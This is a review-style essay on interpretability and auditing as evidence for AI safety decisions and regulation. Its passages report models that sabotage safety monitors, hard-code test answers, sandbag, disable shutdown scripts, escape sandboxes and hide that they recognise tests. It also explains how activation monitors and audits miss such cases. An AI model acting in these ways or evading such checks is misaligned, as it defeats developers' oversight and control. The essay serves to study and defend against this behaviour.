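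Sheshadri and colleagues first tested each tool without the agent. They ran it on fixed prompts, gave all the output to Claude Haiku 4.5 at once, and asked for ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. They also checked how often single outputs contained strong evidence of that behaviour. Some tools that did well on these tests gave the agent little or no help. They call this the *tool-to-agent gap*.

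One cause is that the agent never used plain text completion in two-thirds of the runs that offered it. When the agent could choose the opening words of a reply, it often chose words the target would probably have written anyway, which revealed nothing new.

Tools can also distract the agent. When it could read Petri's summaries, it questioned the target about a third as often, and in half of these runs it asked about ideas from Petri, such as self-preservation, that it almost never raised otherwise. It detected models that defer to users who are wrong more often (41 of 64 runs instead of 17), but detected a strong concern for animal welfare less often (37 instead of 60). Models steered towards honesty often reported faults they did not have, and the agent investigated those too.

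Even good evidence may not lead to the right hypothesis. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that produces only the answers needed to pass the tests. The SAE showed active features for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is a strong clue, but the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating.

The features in that example were relevant and their labels were apparently accurate, so a test of the labels would not have revealed the problem. Similarly, the people who estimated apartment prices with a perfectly faithful formula in front of them became worse at noticing an absurd price. Evaluating a tool's output therefore cannot replace a trial with the auditor who will use it. Nor can a trial replace an evaluation of the output, since a more capable agent than Claude Haiku 4.5 might make better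 use of the same SAE.

### Audits that include harmless models

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, and the agent's instructions state this. The benchmark therefore can't measure false alarms on models without one. The scoring is also generous, because a developer who receives ten suspicions still has most of the work to do if at most one or two are right.

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) describes a game at Anthropic that used five models. Three were versions of an internal Claude model trained to sabotage Anthropic's work, and the other two were harmless. One of the three was asked to repair a crashing safety monitor, and its fix made the functions that detect deception return nothing. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test transcripts for each model, and a researcher who does the same job in Anthropic's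 real audits had two hours to review the results.

The researcher classified all five models correctly. He put the chance of sabotage above 97% for each saboteur and below 50% for each harmless model. The agent's own reports and scores clearly exposed only one saboteur. The agent had nearly always caught the sabotage in its summaries of individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it condensed thousands of transcripts into one report. The researcher recovered that evidence by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores.

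This result is encouraging, but the case was easy because nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide. Three successes also leave the detection rate very uncertain. A method that catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch three out of three about 5% of the time. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that, in a game where some models did hide their abilities, auditors could not reliably distinguish those models from harmless ones. It also reports that probes did better than questioning but raised false alarms.

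### Simple methods on other safety tasks

When a developer already knows what to look for, the simplest tool for reading activations is a linear probe, a classifier that learns a weight for each activation. A more elaborate option is to train the classifier on a few SAE features, which a person can then inspect.

In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda and colleagues (2025), an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, say they expected classifiers built from SAE features to handle unfamiliar data better, but this turned out to be mostly false. AI Frontiers' *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (2025) reports that SAEs did worse than a simple baseline at detecting harmful intent in users' messages, and that DeepMind deprioritized SAE research that March. A likely reason for these results is that an SAE's features are not learned for the task, and the classifier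 loses whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, while a probe can use everything in the activations.

Nanda and colleagues still recommend SAEs for exploration, when researchers don't know what they are looking for. AuditBench involves this kind of exploration, but SAEs gave its agent little benefit on average. Their usefulness for exploration may therefore depend on a skilled person interpreting the features.

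Internal methods have a clearer advantage when a model behaves well only because it recognises a test. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed misaligned behaviour in 0% of Anthropic's existing alignment tests, partly because it had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers at Anthropic subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the activations, the rate rose to about 8%. Asking the same questions again would not have revealed this misaligned behaviour. SAEs did not beat simple steering here either. The 8% may not be the model's true rate, because the steering removed only part of the awareness and disturbing the activations can change behaviour in other ways.

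Internal methods were unnecessary on another task, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a simulated computer terminal and had been told that it would be shut down partway through. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when asked to allow the shutdown. Nanda and colleagues read its chain of thought, which suggested that conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to accept the shutdown had confused the model. When they edited the prompt to say that the shutdown took priority, Gemini always complied. Analysing the activations would have taken far longer and could hardly have given a more useful answer.

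### Planted behaviours and natural ones

Success in these games may not carry over to flaws that arise on their own in training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that training a model on a narrow task changes a small, readable part of its activations. A tendency that builds up gradually during training may be more spread out. The training method can also leave clues that are unrelated to the behaviour and that a natural flaw might not leave. Using many automatic prompts to have models continue raw text exposed 86.6% of the behaviours in models that had learned from documents and received the weaker concealment training, presumably because those models had been trained on raw text.

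Auditors of a model with a planted problem also know that the problem exists and that it can be described briefly. In an ordinary model, the problem may be a loose collection of behaviors that no one has named, and auditors have no obvious point at which to stop looking.

But a planted behaviour can also be harder to find. AuditBench trained its models not to confess, whereas a model with an accidental flaw wouldn't have had that training. Similarly, Taylor and colleagues point out that models trained directly to underperform don't need to reason about it, so their chains of thought don't reveal it, whereas a model that decided to underperform might write down its plan. Detection rates from these games therefore can't simply be adjusted up or down for real models. Testing tools on several kinds of planted model, as AuditBench does, at least shows how much the results depend on the training.

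### What a clean audit is worth

If an audit finds nothing, the chance that the model still has a hidden behaviour depends on the prior chance that it has one (p), the share of hidden behaviours that such audits detect (d), and the share of harmless models that they wrongly flag (f).

chance that a clean audit is wrong = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose 100 of 1,000 models have a hidden behaviour. If audits detect 58% of these, the rate for the best tool in AuditBench, the other 42 pass. If audits also flag 10% of the 900 harmless models (an assumed figure), 810 of those pass. Of the 852 models that pass, 42 have a hidden behaviour, so a clean audit roughly halves the probability that a model has one, from 10% to 4.9%.

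The table gives the same calculation for other cases, still with 10% false alarms. The 22% is the average success rate on AuditBench's hardest models, and the 95% is hypothetical.

| Chance of a hidden behaviour before the audit | Audit detects 22% | Audit detects 58% | Audit detects 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.9% | 0.5% | 0.06% |
| 10% | 8.8% | 4.9% | 0.6% |
| 50% | 46% | 32% | 5.3% |

An audit that detects 22% of hidden behaviours hardly changes the odds. The table also shows that the result depends heavily on the starting estimate, which is mostly guesswork for a real model.

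Repeating the audit helps less than the average success rate suggests. If each attempt had an independent 35.5% chance of success, which is the average for chat alone, ten attempts would all fail only about 1% of the time. But that average combines behaviours the agent nearly always found, such as flattery, with others it hardly ever found. If the true rate for the sceptic about AI regulation was one in 16, ten attempts would all fail 52% of the time. So when this sort of audit finds nothing, that is good evidence that the model doesn't flatter people but poor evidence that it has no secret loyalty. Auditors should report detection rates for each kind of behaviour, and a second audit is most useful when it uses a different method.

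### Measurable tasks or complete understanding

These results bear on a dispute about what interpretability research is for. Nanda and colleagues used to aim to reverse-engineer whole networks. They now advocate *pragmatic interpretability*, in which a researcher picks a goal that matters for safety and then a *proxy task*, whose results can be measured on today's models and would indicate progress towards the goal. For example, an auditing game could be the proxy task for catching models that scheme against their developers.

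Their main evidence is their own experience. They spent much of 2024 working on SAEs and judged progress by how accurately the SAEs rebuilt activations at a given sparsity. The error fell, but they could not say what a lower error would let anyone do. They learned much more from testing on practical tasks. They now try prompting, steering, probes and reading the chain of thought first, and develop a new method only if these fail. They warn that proxy tasks can also mislead. A lie detector that only recognises sentences like "I should lie now" could get a perfect score on a benchmark but miss every lie told without such a sentence.

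A commenter on a post by Nanda and colleagues objected that the most important discoveries come from curiosity, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance what their work would be good for. Nanda and colleagues accept that this might be true, but disagree among themselves about how much weight to give it. They answer that most researchers already prefer curiosity-driven work, so a researcher now choosing a problem should probably choose a practical one.

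Leo Gao, a researcher at OpenAI, argues for understanding models completely in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025). He compares practical methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives the programmer only a little information per experiment and can create a false picture. A proper debugger exposes all the wrong assumptions at once. Gao also expects future AI systems to be very different from current ones. A fix that works now may therefore stop working, and people have a better chance of foreseeing the failure if they know why the fix works.

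As evidence of progress, Gao compares the IOI circuit, which has 26 attention heads and does not account for the MLPs, with his team's recent circuits. These explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (a single head in GPT-2 Small has 64 channels). They also pass a harder test, in which the researchers replace everything outside the circuit with its average over all kinds of training text, not just over similar sentences. However, the circuits come from new models that the team trained to have few connections. Gao thinks the techniques could be extended to existing models, but that is a guess. He also says that every current method scores zero on the strictest measures of understanding his field has devised.

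One reply to Gao argues that the goal is unattainable, because to be certain about even a single answer, a person would have to rule out any hidden structure in the network that could invalidate it. Backup heads and heads that work against the right answer, both of which appear in the IOI circuit, make even approximate arguments difficult. The commenter still wants the research to continue, as do Nanda and colleagues, so the practical disagreement is mostly about how many people should work on it. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a response to both posts, argues that each side is right about something important but also misses something.

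We can't use auditing games to decide between the pragmatic case and Gao's argument. They test what works on present models, which favors the pragmatic case, while Gao's argument is about systems that do not yet exist. But the results give some reason to doubt his claim that seeing inside a model makes it easier to tell what is going on, since this was often untrue for AuditBench's agent with today's partial tools.

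### Actionability as a criterion

Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, propose a standard that could apply to both kinds of research. Work is *actionable* if its insights lead people to make decisions they would not otherwise have made, for a purpose outside interpretability. They grade it on two scales. *Concreteness* is how precisely the work specifies the action, from "could inform safety research" to full instructions. *Validation* is how well the researchers have shown that the action helps.

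An SAE study that ends by suggesting uses in monitoring would score low on both concreteness and validation. If the researchers specify a monitor but never run it, the study is concrete but not validated. To score well on validation, they would have to build the monitor and measure what it catches. The accompanying checklist covers whether the method beats standard alternatives such as prompting and fine-tuning, works in other settings and with other random seeds, and leaves the model's other abilities intact.

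Orgad and colleagues say that exploratory work is still valuable and need not have immediate benefits. They report that 21.8% of the papers submitted to a 2025 workshop on actionable interpretability had at least one reviewer who considered the work insufficiently actionable. That share is high, given that the people submitting had chosen a workshop on this topic.

They also claim that a successful application is evidence that an insight reflects the model's real behaviour, but this evidence is limited. In Jacovi and Goldberg's example, highlighting that had nothing to do with the model's reasoning still led users to better decisions. Similarly, a steering direction can reduce bad behaviour even if its label is completely wrong. Actionability is a good test of whether to use a method, but developers also need faithfulness tests if they want to know why the method works or whether it will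 work on the next model.

### The sceptics and their critics

In an April 2025 essay, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, described a "tantalizing possibility" of understanding AI systems before they become overwhelmingly powerful. A critique published in AI Frontiers the following month argues that mechanistic interpretability is probably the wrong approach.

One objection in the critique is that there is no reason to expect a model stored in terabytes of numbers to have an explanation short enough for a person to grasp. If it had one, a far smaller model could presumably do the same job. Weather is also a complex system, and meteorologists don't predict it by following molecules. Any short explanation of a model will leave out unusual cases, which are often the dangerous ones.

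The other reason is the track record. AI Frontiers calls the returns "roughly nonexistent". DeepMind researchers spent months on a circuit in Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, and the parts they identified did less well when the task's format changed slightly. AI Frontiers also cites heat maps that failed the randomisation check, although some heat-map methods passed it and even Guided BackProp passed a fairer version.

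*Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025), by Christopher Potts of Stanford University, answers arguments of this kind without naming the critique. Potts argues that neural networks should be easier to understand than living things because they are closed systems that people designed and can inspect completely, and biologists have not given up on understanding living things. He also lists improvements that came from studying how networks work, including a leading image classifier in 2013 and better ways for language models to handle long texts.

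The argument from complexity is strongest against claims about a whole model. An explanation of one refusal only has to describe what mattered in that case, not compress terabytes. But a claim that a model has no hidden trigger covers everything in the model, and no one has answered the argument against claims of that kind.

Potts largely agrees with the sceptics about safety. When GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed from its behaviour, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the system prompt. As far as is publicly known, no analysis of the model's internals played a part. If his livelihood depended on assessing a model's risks, Potts would rely on massive adversarial testing for now and invest in interpretability for when such tests begin to fail. The audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 later in 2025 may be the first clear case of such tests beginning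 to fail.

The method that helped in that audit, subtracting a direction for evaluation awareness, adjusts a pattern of activity across many neurons. The AI Frontiers critique recommends studying and adjusting such patterns. It objects to explanations built up from single neurons and circuits, not to looking inside models in general.

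## Using explanations as evidence in safety decisions and regulation

In deciding whether to release Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic used a steering experiment that suppressed the model's recognition of tests and exposed misaligned behaviour. Anthropic still released the model, so the finding qualified the behavioural evidence without overturning it. The most important control for such a result is to subtract random vectors of the same size.

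Developers publish this kind of evidence in *system cards*, which describe the tests of a particular model, and in *risk reports*, which make a broader argument about how dangerous their models are.

### Internal evidence in recent decisions

Test recognition has since become a bigger problem. In November 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, two versions of the same model with different safeguards. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes more than 1,800 test scenarios, most of which a model could solve only by escaping a deliberately weakened sandbox, an environment meant to isolate it. Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

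The 3.1% result looks like a great improvement, but Mythos 5.2 may have either learned to respect the sandbox or become better at spotting the test. The new versions said they suspected a test more often than any other recent Claude model did, which Anthropic says makes their real-world behaviour harder to predict. Counting these remarks doesn't settle which explanation is right, since a model can recognise a test without writing that it has. An experiment on the model's activations could help distinguish the two.

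Anthropic assessed the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes situations as low, drawing on monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts, external testing and interpretability research. The blogger thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed that misalignment risk was low, but complained that such ratings ultimately depend on "vibes" and asked what number would have crossed the threshold for biological weapons. The same question applies to interpretability evidence, because readers can't tell how much that evidence affected the rating unless the developer states in advance which result would raise it.

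In its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", its most recent change to the rating. It attributed the increase to greater uncertainty after disclosures about its models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. It kept the rating at "low" three weeks later in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5.

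OpenAI uses activations more directly, to trigger a process that can stop a training run. The company expanded its monitoring after its agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), classifiers inspect the activations at every token the model generates and pass possible problems to automated investigators. The investigators examine the model's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events. If an alert suggests that the model has crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

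To work as alarms, the classifiers need to catch nearly all misconduct, but they don't have to detect a pattern that the model itself uses. Suppose 100 of a million runs involve misconduct, and the classifiers flag 95 of these and 1% of the rest. Fewer than 1% of the roughly 10,100 alerts are genuine, which is why OpenAI needs investigators. But the investigators only see what the classifiers flag, so they can't find the five runs the classifiers missed.

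### Main support or one of several

A *safety case* is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) notes that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, and proposes that AI companies and governments use them too. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) also defines a safety case as applying to a given context. An argument that a model is safe in a sealed sandbox therefore doesn't show that the same model is safe with internet access.

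In 2024, Anthropic published sketches of safety cases for AI. The company thought a mathematical guarantee of safety was probably infeasible, and wanted a clear, checkable argument that ideally sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe. It said a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

An explanation is the main support for a safety case if the conclusion fails without it. Suppose a developer gives a model internet access because an analysis of its circuits found no mechanism for deceiving people. If the analysis missed one, the safety case includes no other safeguard. The developer would need evidence that the analysis was complete, which no current method can provide for a large model. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using mechanistic interpretability for safety.

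If the developer also keeps the model in a sandbox and monitors its actions, the explanation can be weaker, provided that the three protections don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the explanation, the sandbox and the monitoring each have a 10% chance of failing. If they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is 0.1%. But if there is a 5% chance that the model recognises tests well enough to make all three fail, that chance is at least 5%.

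Anthropic had trouble with this kind of design. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about its early work on risk reports, described a plan to make three arguments on largely independent grounds, one of which would have used evidence about the model's capabilities. By the time of the talk, the speaker considered the plan "not that workable".

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, instead argues through eight connected claims. Claim 3 is that the models are very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that Anthropic doesn't know about. It has four supports:

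- experience with earlier Anthropic models
- experience with training processes designed to be adversarial
- the training that these particular models received
- the alignment assessment

Anthropic rates such misalignment as only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" based on each support alone, so "very unlikely" depends on combining them. Evidence from inside the models would mainly bear on the alignment assessment. Even if that assessment were worthless, three supports for Claim 3 would remain, as would a separate claim that Anthropic would be somewhat likely to mitigate the harm from pervasive misalignment. But one limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. That could weaken more than one support, since Anthropic's experience with earlier models presumably came partly from similar tests.

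### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Safety cases usually concern the use of a finished system. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (28 September 2026) proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power would be difficult.

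*How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, describes safeguards that mostly concern training data, containment and monitoring, but explanations matter to two of them. Developers should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block further progress. They should also prevent automated graders from seeing a model's chain of thought, because training might otherwise teach the model to write reasoning that evades monitors. Hiding the chain of thought from graders doesn't test whether the reasoning is faithful, but it removes one incentive for the model to conceal things.

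A blocking threshold addresses thezvi's complaint because it commits the developer to a decision before the result is known. However, it is only as reliable as the measurement. If developers count written remarks about being tested, a model that stops making such remarks will pass even if it still recognises tests.

According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases by November. It uses several layers of protection so that it depends less on any one of them. During training, it relies heavily on sandboxes because it can't yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm. The chain of thought, the model's account of its reasoning, supports monitoring, which is another of these layers. OpenAI evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

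Outside assessors will check some of this work. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Goodfire's researchers will analyse models during training runs to help with debugging and alignment. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that this analysis is mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings. The analysis may help OpenAI fix a model, but that is different from independently judging a safety claim.

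Apollo Research comes closer to that, with a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. A reader may therefore learn that an internal analysis supported a claim without seeing the analysis's controls, though Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access falls short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged.

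*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) raises the more basic objection that there is little to verify yet. Companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an assessor could clearly confirm or refute, and there is no settled method for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. Cotra is right about claims as broad as "this model will remain under control". But assessors can test narrower claims, such as whether suppressing a model's recognition that it is being tested changes its behaviour, if developers state them precisely and release the evidence.

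### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act contains explanation duties for *high-risk* systems, such as those that employers use to select job applicants or banks use to assess borrowers. A general-purpose model isn't high-risk in this sense merely because it is powerful, so these duties don't govern a company's decision to continue a frontier training run. Three provisions matter most:

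- *Article 13* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that deployers, the organisations using them, can interpret the output and use it appropriately.
- *Article 86* gives people affected by certain decisions a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.
- *Annex IV* lists what providers must put in their technical documentation. This includes "the general logic of the AI system" and an assessment of the technical measures needed to help people interpret its outputs.

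None of them sets a test of faithfulness. Article 13 comes closest to requiring usefulness. Seth and Sankarapu read it as requiring transparent and interpretable systems, and conclude that compliance will need standard metrics for explanations. But a bank can interpret a credit score of 0.7 and use it properly if it knows what the number means and for which applicants it is unreliable. It doesn't necessarily need to know how the model calculated the score.

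Article 86 is more demanding because the explanation concerns an actual decision. Suppose a bank tells a rejected applicant that low income was the main reason. That explanation is clear, but it would be false if the model had hardly used income and had relied on the applicant's postcode. Legislators presumably didn't intend a false reason to count as "meaningful", yet Article 86 doesn't specify how to check whether a reason is true. The bank could change the income figure, rerun the model and see whether the output changes. Even a faithful account of the model might not be enough, because a member of staff may have made the final decision, and the applicant is also entitled to know what part the model played in it.

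Mahale, whose circuit analyses often produced conflicting statements, proposes a rule for evidence in Annex IV documentation. An explanation is *filable* at tolerance α if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of defensible analyses that lead to the most common statement. With a tolerance of 20%, at least 80% must agree. The circuits for choosing the right name in GPT-2 Small reached only 41%. The simplest statement that Mahale designed for an affected person had just two possible versions, and the more common one still reached only 73%.

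The rule usefully tests whether a second auditor would agree, but it doesn't show that an explanation is faithful, because every analysis could share the same error. A provider could also raise agreement by making the statement vaguer. Annex IV requires only a description of the system's "general logic", which a provider might give without claiming to have found a circuit.

A 2026 amendment gives providers more time to meet the high-risk duties. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), these duties now start on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act, such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety rules, such as medical devices. Article 86 is in a different chapter from the main high-risk duties, so the postponement may not apply to it in the same way.

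### NIST's principles and the ISO/IEC documents

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) does name faithfulness as a goal. In *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2021), it set out the following principles:

1. *Explanation*. The system provides evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
2. *Meaningful*. The intended audience can understand the explanation.
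3. *Explanation accuracy*. The explanation correctly reflects why the system produced the output, or how it works.
4. *Knowledge limits*. The system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is sufficiently confident in its output.

A fluent but invented reason could satisfy the first two principles, but it would violate the third, explanation accuracy. NIST distinguishes this from decision accuracy, which allows for a system that makes a correct decision for reasons other than those it gives. The principles are voluntary and don't include a measure or a pass mark for explanation accuracy, so an organisation that adopts them still has to choose a faithfulness test and defend the choice.

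The international standards bodies ISO and IEC have focused on shared vocabulary and guidance. ISO/IEC 22989, from 2022, defines explainability as a system's ability to express the important factors behind its results in a way humans can understand. This implies that the factors should be the real ones, but the definition doesn't give auditors a way to check them. ISO/IEC TS 6254, a technical specification from 2025, covers objectives and approaches for explaining AI systems to different groups of people. It can help a company choose a type of explanation, but following it doesn't prove that a given explanation is faithful.

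### A claim before a safety board

Suppose a developer wants to give a new model, M, wider access to the internet, and makes this claim to its safety board (all the figures are invented):

> M used forbidden credentials in 3% of 1,800 sandbox tests. The rate would stay below 6% on the same tasks if M did not recognise them as tests.

The board first needs evidence that a direction in M's activations tracks whether M recognizes a test. The direction should distinguish tests from real work even when the two have similar wording. Current methods can provide this evidence for familiar kinds of test. The developer then subtracts the direction, reruns the 1,800 scenarios, and does the same with random directions as a control.

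| Change to M's activations | Scenarios with forbidden credentials | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54 | 3.0% |
| Random directions subtracted | 61 | 3.4% |
| Test-recognition direction subtracted | 81 | 4.5% |

The last rate is below 6% and exceeds the control by only 1.1 points. If the runs are independent, the 95% confidence interval for that difference is −0.2 to 2.4 points. A board might accept the claim based on these results alone.

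But the subtraction may have removed only part of M's recognition that it is being tested. To estimate how much, the board asks for the same experiment on a second model, which the developer has trained to use forbidden credentials in 30% of tasks when it believes nobody is watching and in 3% of tests it recognises. Subtracting the direction raises this model's rate in tests by 15 percentage points more than subtracting random directions does. The method therefore recovers about 56% of the 27-point gap between the two rates.

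If the method works equally well on M, the true increase could be as large as 2.4/0.56 = 4.3 points, which would make the rate 7.3%. The evidence therefore doesn't establish the claim. With four times as many scenarios and the same results, the upper limit would still be about 6.1%, even ignoring the uncertainty in the 56%.

That correction is also the least reliable part of the calculation. As with auditing games, the planted behaviour may be easier or harder to expose than one that arose naturally. Current methods also cannot rule out that M has another way to recognise a test.

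The board could still let M continue training in a sandbox without internet access, with monitors that can stop the run, because that decision doesn't require the claim to be true. It should not approve wider access based on the 3% figure.

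## Where explainable AI and safety interpretability agree and disagree

Most published research in explainable AI (XAI) and mechanistic interpretability has neither exact definitions nor tests on the people who will use the explanations. The two fields disagree about how much this weakness matters.

### What researchers publish and what practitioners do

Moshkovitz and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, answer 20 yes-or-no questions about each of the 617 conference papers in their sample. Some of the results were:

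| The paper claims to include | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| A new method | 77% |
| A test of faithfulness | 56% |
| A new evaluation metric | 17% |
| A formal definition of interpretability or explainability | 11% |
| A user study | 11% |

Papers that proposed a new method outnumbered those that reported a user study by seven to one. The model recorded only what papers claimed, so a weak faithfulness test counted as much as a strong one. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88% of them, but with so few checks, the true agreement rate could plausibly be anywhere from 70% to 96%.

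The sample is also an imperfect match for their criticism of post-hoc methods, which explain a model after training, because only a quarter of the papers claimed to be mainly about such methods. Half were about models designed to be interpretable from the start, whose developers have less reason to test whether an explanation matches the model. The 56% may therefore understate how often researchers test post-hoc explanations. User studies were also more common in a smaller sample from 2025, at 19% for a computer vision conference and 20% for a computational linguistics conference. Neither sample included conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

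In the accompanying survey of 34 people who had used post-hoc methods, 15 (44.1%) said they did not know how to check an explanation's quality. The most common way of judging correctness, also reported by 15 people, was to compare explanations with expert knowledge. By Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, this comparison tests plausibility, not faithfulness. Even so, about three-quarters said the explanations had helped them significantly or moderately.

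The survey had 34 respondents, so the 95% confidence interval for the 44.1% runs from about 29% to 61%. Moshkovitz and colleagues acknowledge that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part. Most respondents (24 of the 34) worked in academia. Only four had used mechanistic interpretability, so the survey provides little evidence about practice in that field.

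### How one field became two

Both communities now publish at the same conferences. Of the 617 papers, 19% were mainly about mechanistic interpretability and 18% about feature attribution. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) explains how researchers with such similar interests came to work separately. It covers only one neighbouring group, the natural language processing (NLP) researchers who were already analysing language models, rather than XAI as a whole.

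Researchers in natural language processing were publishing studies of neural networks by 2016 and held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018. Chris Olah introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image-recognition networks, to distinguish the analysis of circuits from heat maps, which were drawing increasing criticism. The approach was new in computer vision, but when Olah's group turned to language models in 2021, other researchers had already spent years using probes and studying attention patterns and individual neurons in that field.

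Many who joined the new movement came from outside NLP, and some from outside machine learning. They often joined because they believed that AI might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023, they shared most of their work on blogs, forums and chat servers. Some opposed formal publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many NLP researchers did not know this work existed.

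When safety interpretability researchers began to publish at conferences, established researchers accused them of rediscovering old results. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, complained in 2023 that one paper ignored about five years of research, including direct precedents and better baselines. A popular guide also credited activation patching to a 2022 paper, although two groups had applied it to neural networks in 2020.

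Researchers who neglect older work can also miss its controls. In 2018 and 2019, NLP researchers reported that probes could seem to extract more information from random representations than from trained ones. Heap and colleagues gave a similar warning about description scores for SAE features in 2025, when the scores were already widely used. The control had not been entirely forgotten, since Anthropic had tried SAEs on a random model in 2023.

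Critics are right that the newcomers rediscovered particular tools, but some of the newcomers' work was new. Saphra and Wiegreffe credit them with moving from studying single attention heads to studying how pairs of heads work together, and with much of the field's recent growth. Much of the evidence for the quarrel consists of social media posts. Relations have since improved, and Saphra is a co-author of the survey by Barez and colleagues, which traces the field's ideas back to neural-network research of the 1980s.

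### Shared rules with different meanings

The two communities largely agree on what a careless evaluation looks like. Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness usually necessary but rarely sufficient. Barez and colleagues complain that their own field tends to reward persuasive explanations over faithful ones, and they want researchers to compare each method with simple baselines, such as individual neurons or random directions. Lan and colleagues ask for tests on random models and shuffled labels. They cite the 2018 randomisation checks for heat maps, which Moshkovitz and colleagues also consider a good example of research whose claims could be proved wrong.

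The agreement is weaker than it looks, because researchers use the same words for different properties. "Completeness" has had at least four meanings:

| Who uses the term | What a complete explanation does |
|---|---|
| Developers of SHAP and Integrated Gradients | Its scores add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline |
| Wang and colleagues | It still matches the model when the same heads are missing from both |
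| Barez and colleagues | It accounts for most of the behaviour |
| Moshkovitz and colleagues | It covers enough for its intended use |

A circuit might account for 90% of a behaviour but fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test because it leaves out a backup route. It is also incomplete in the last sense if a user cares about the other 10%.

"Faithfulness" is just as ambiguous. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the model, and *explanatory faithfulness* if its intermediate steps also match the model's. For a network that computes XOR, "A or B, but not both" and "A without B, or B without A" are equally faithful behaviourally, but a particular network may follow the steps of only one, or of neither. A paper that reports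 a "faithful" circuit should say which kind it tested.

### Explanations for a user or for science

Moshkovitz and colleagues hold that explanations are valuable only if the people who receive them can understand and act on them. They give the example of a heat map that correctly highlights a breast lesion in a scan. If the radiologist had already found the lesion, the map adds no information about the diagnosis or what to do next.

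Moshkovitz and colleagues' best argument is that explainability has no measure of progress comparable to predictive accuracy in deep learning, so more methods may only add to the confusion. They are replying to defenders of method development, who argue that explanation methods might advance without a good theory, as deep learning long did. Deep learning researchers, however, could see predictions becoming more accurate. Specifying a user and a measurable task would give explainability researchers a similar way to track progress.

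Ayonrinde and Jaburi are interested in neural networks themselves and treat applications as secondary. Barez and colleagues also defend curiosity as a motive. A network trained on chess or Go may have found solutions that its developers did not anticipate, and people could learn from them. Researchers could not say who would benefit from such a discovery, or design a user study for it, before they made it.

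The disagreement is limited to work that promises a practical benefit, because Moshkovitz and colleagues exempt work on model internals whose main goal is scientific understanding. Much safety research promises one, although Barez and colleagues say that the link between understanding a model and making it safer is largely untested. If a paper presents a circuit as a step towards catching deception, the intended user is an auditor, and reviewers can reasonably ask whether the work helps auditors.

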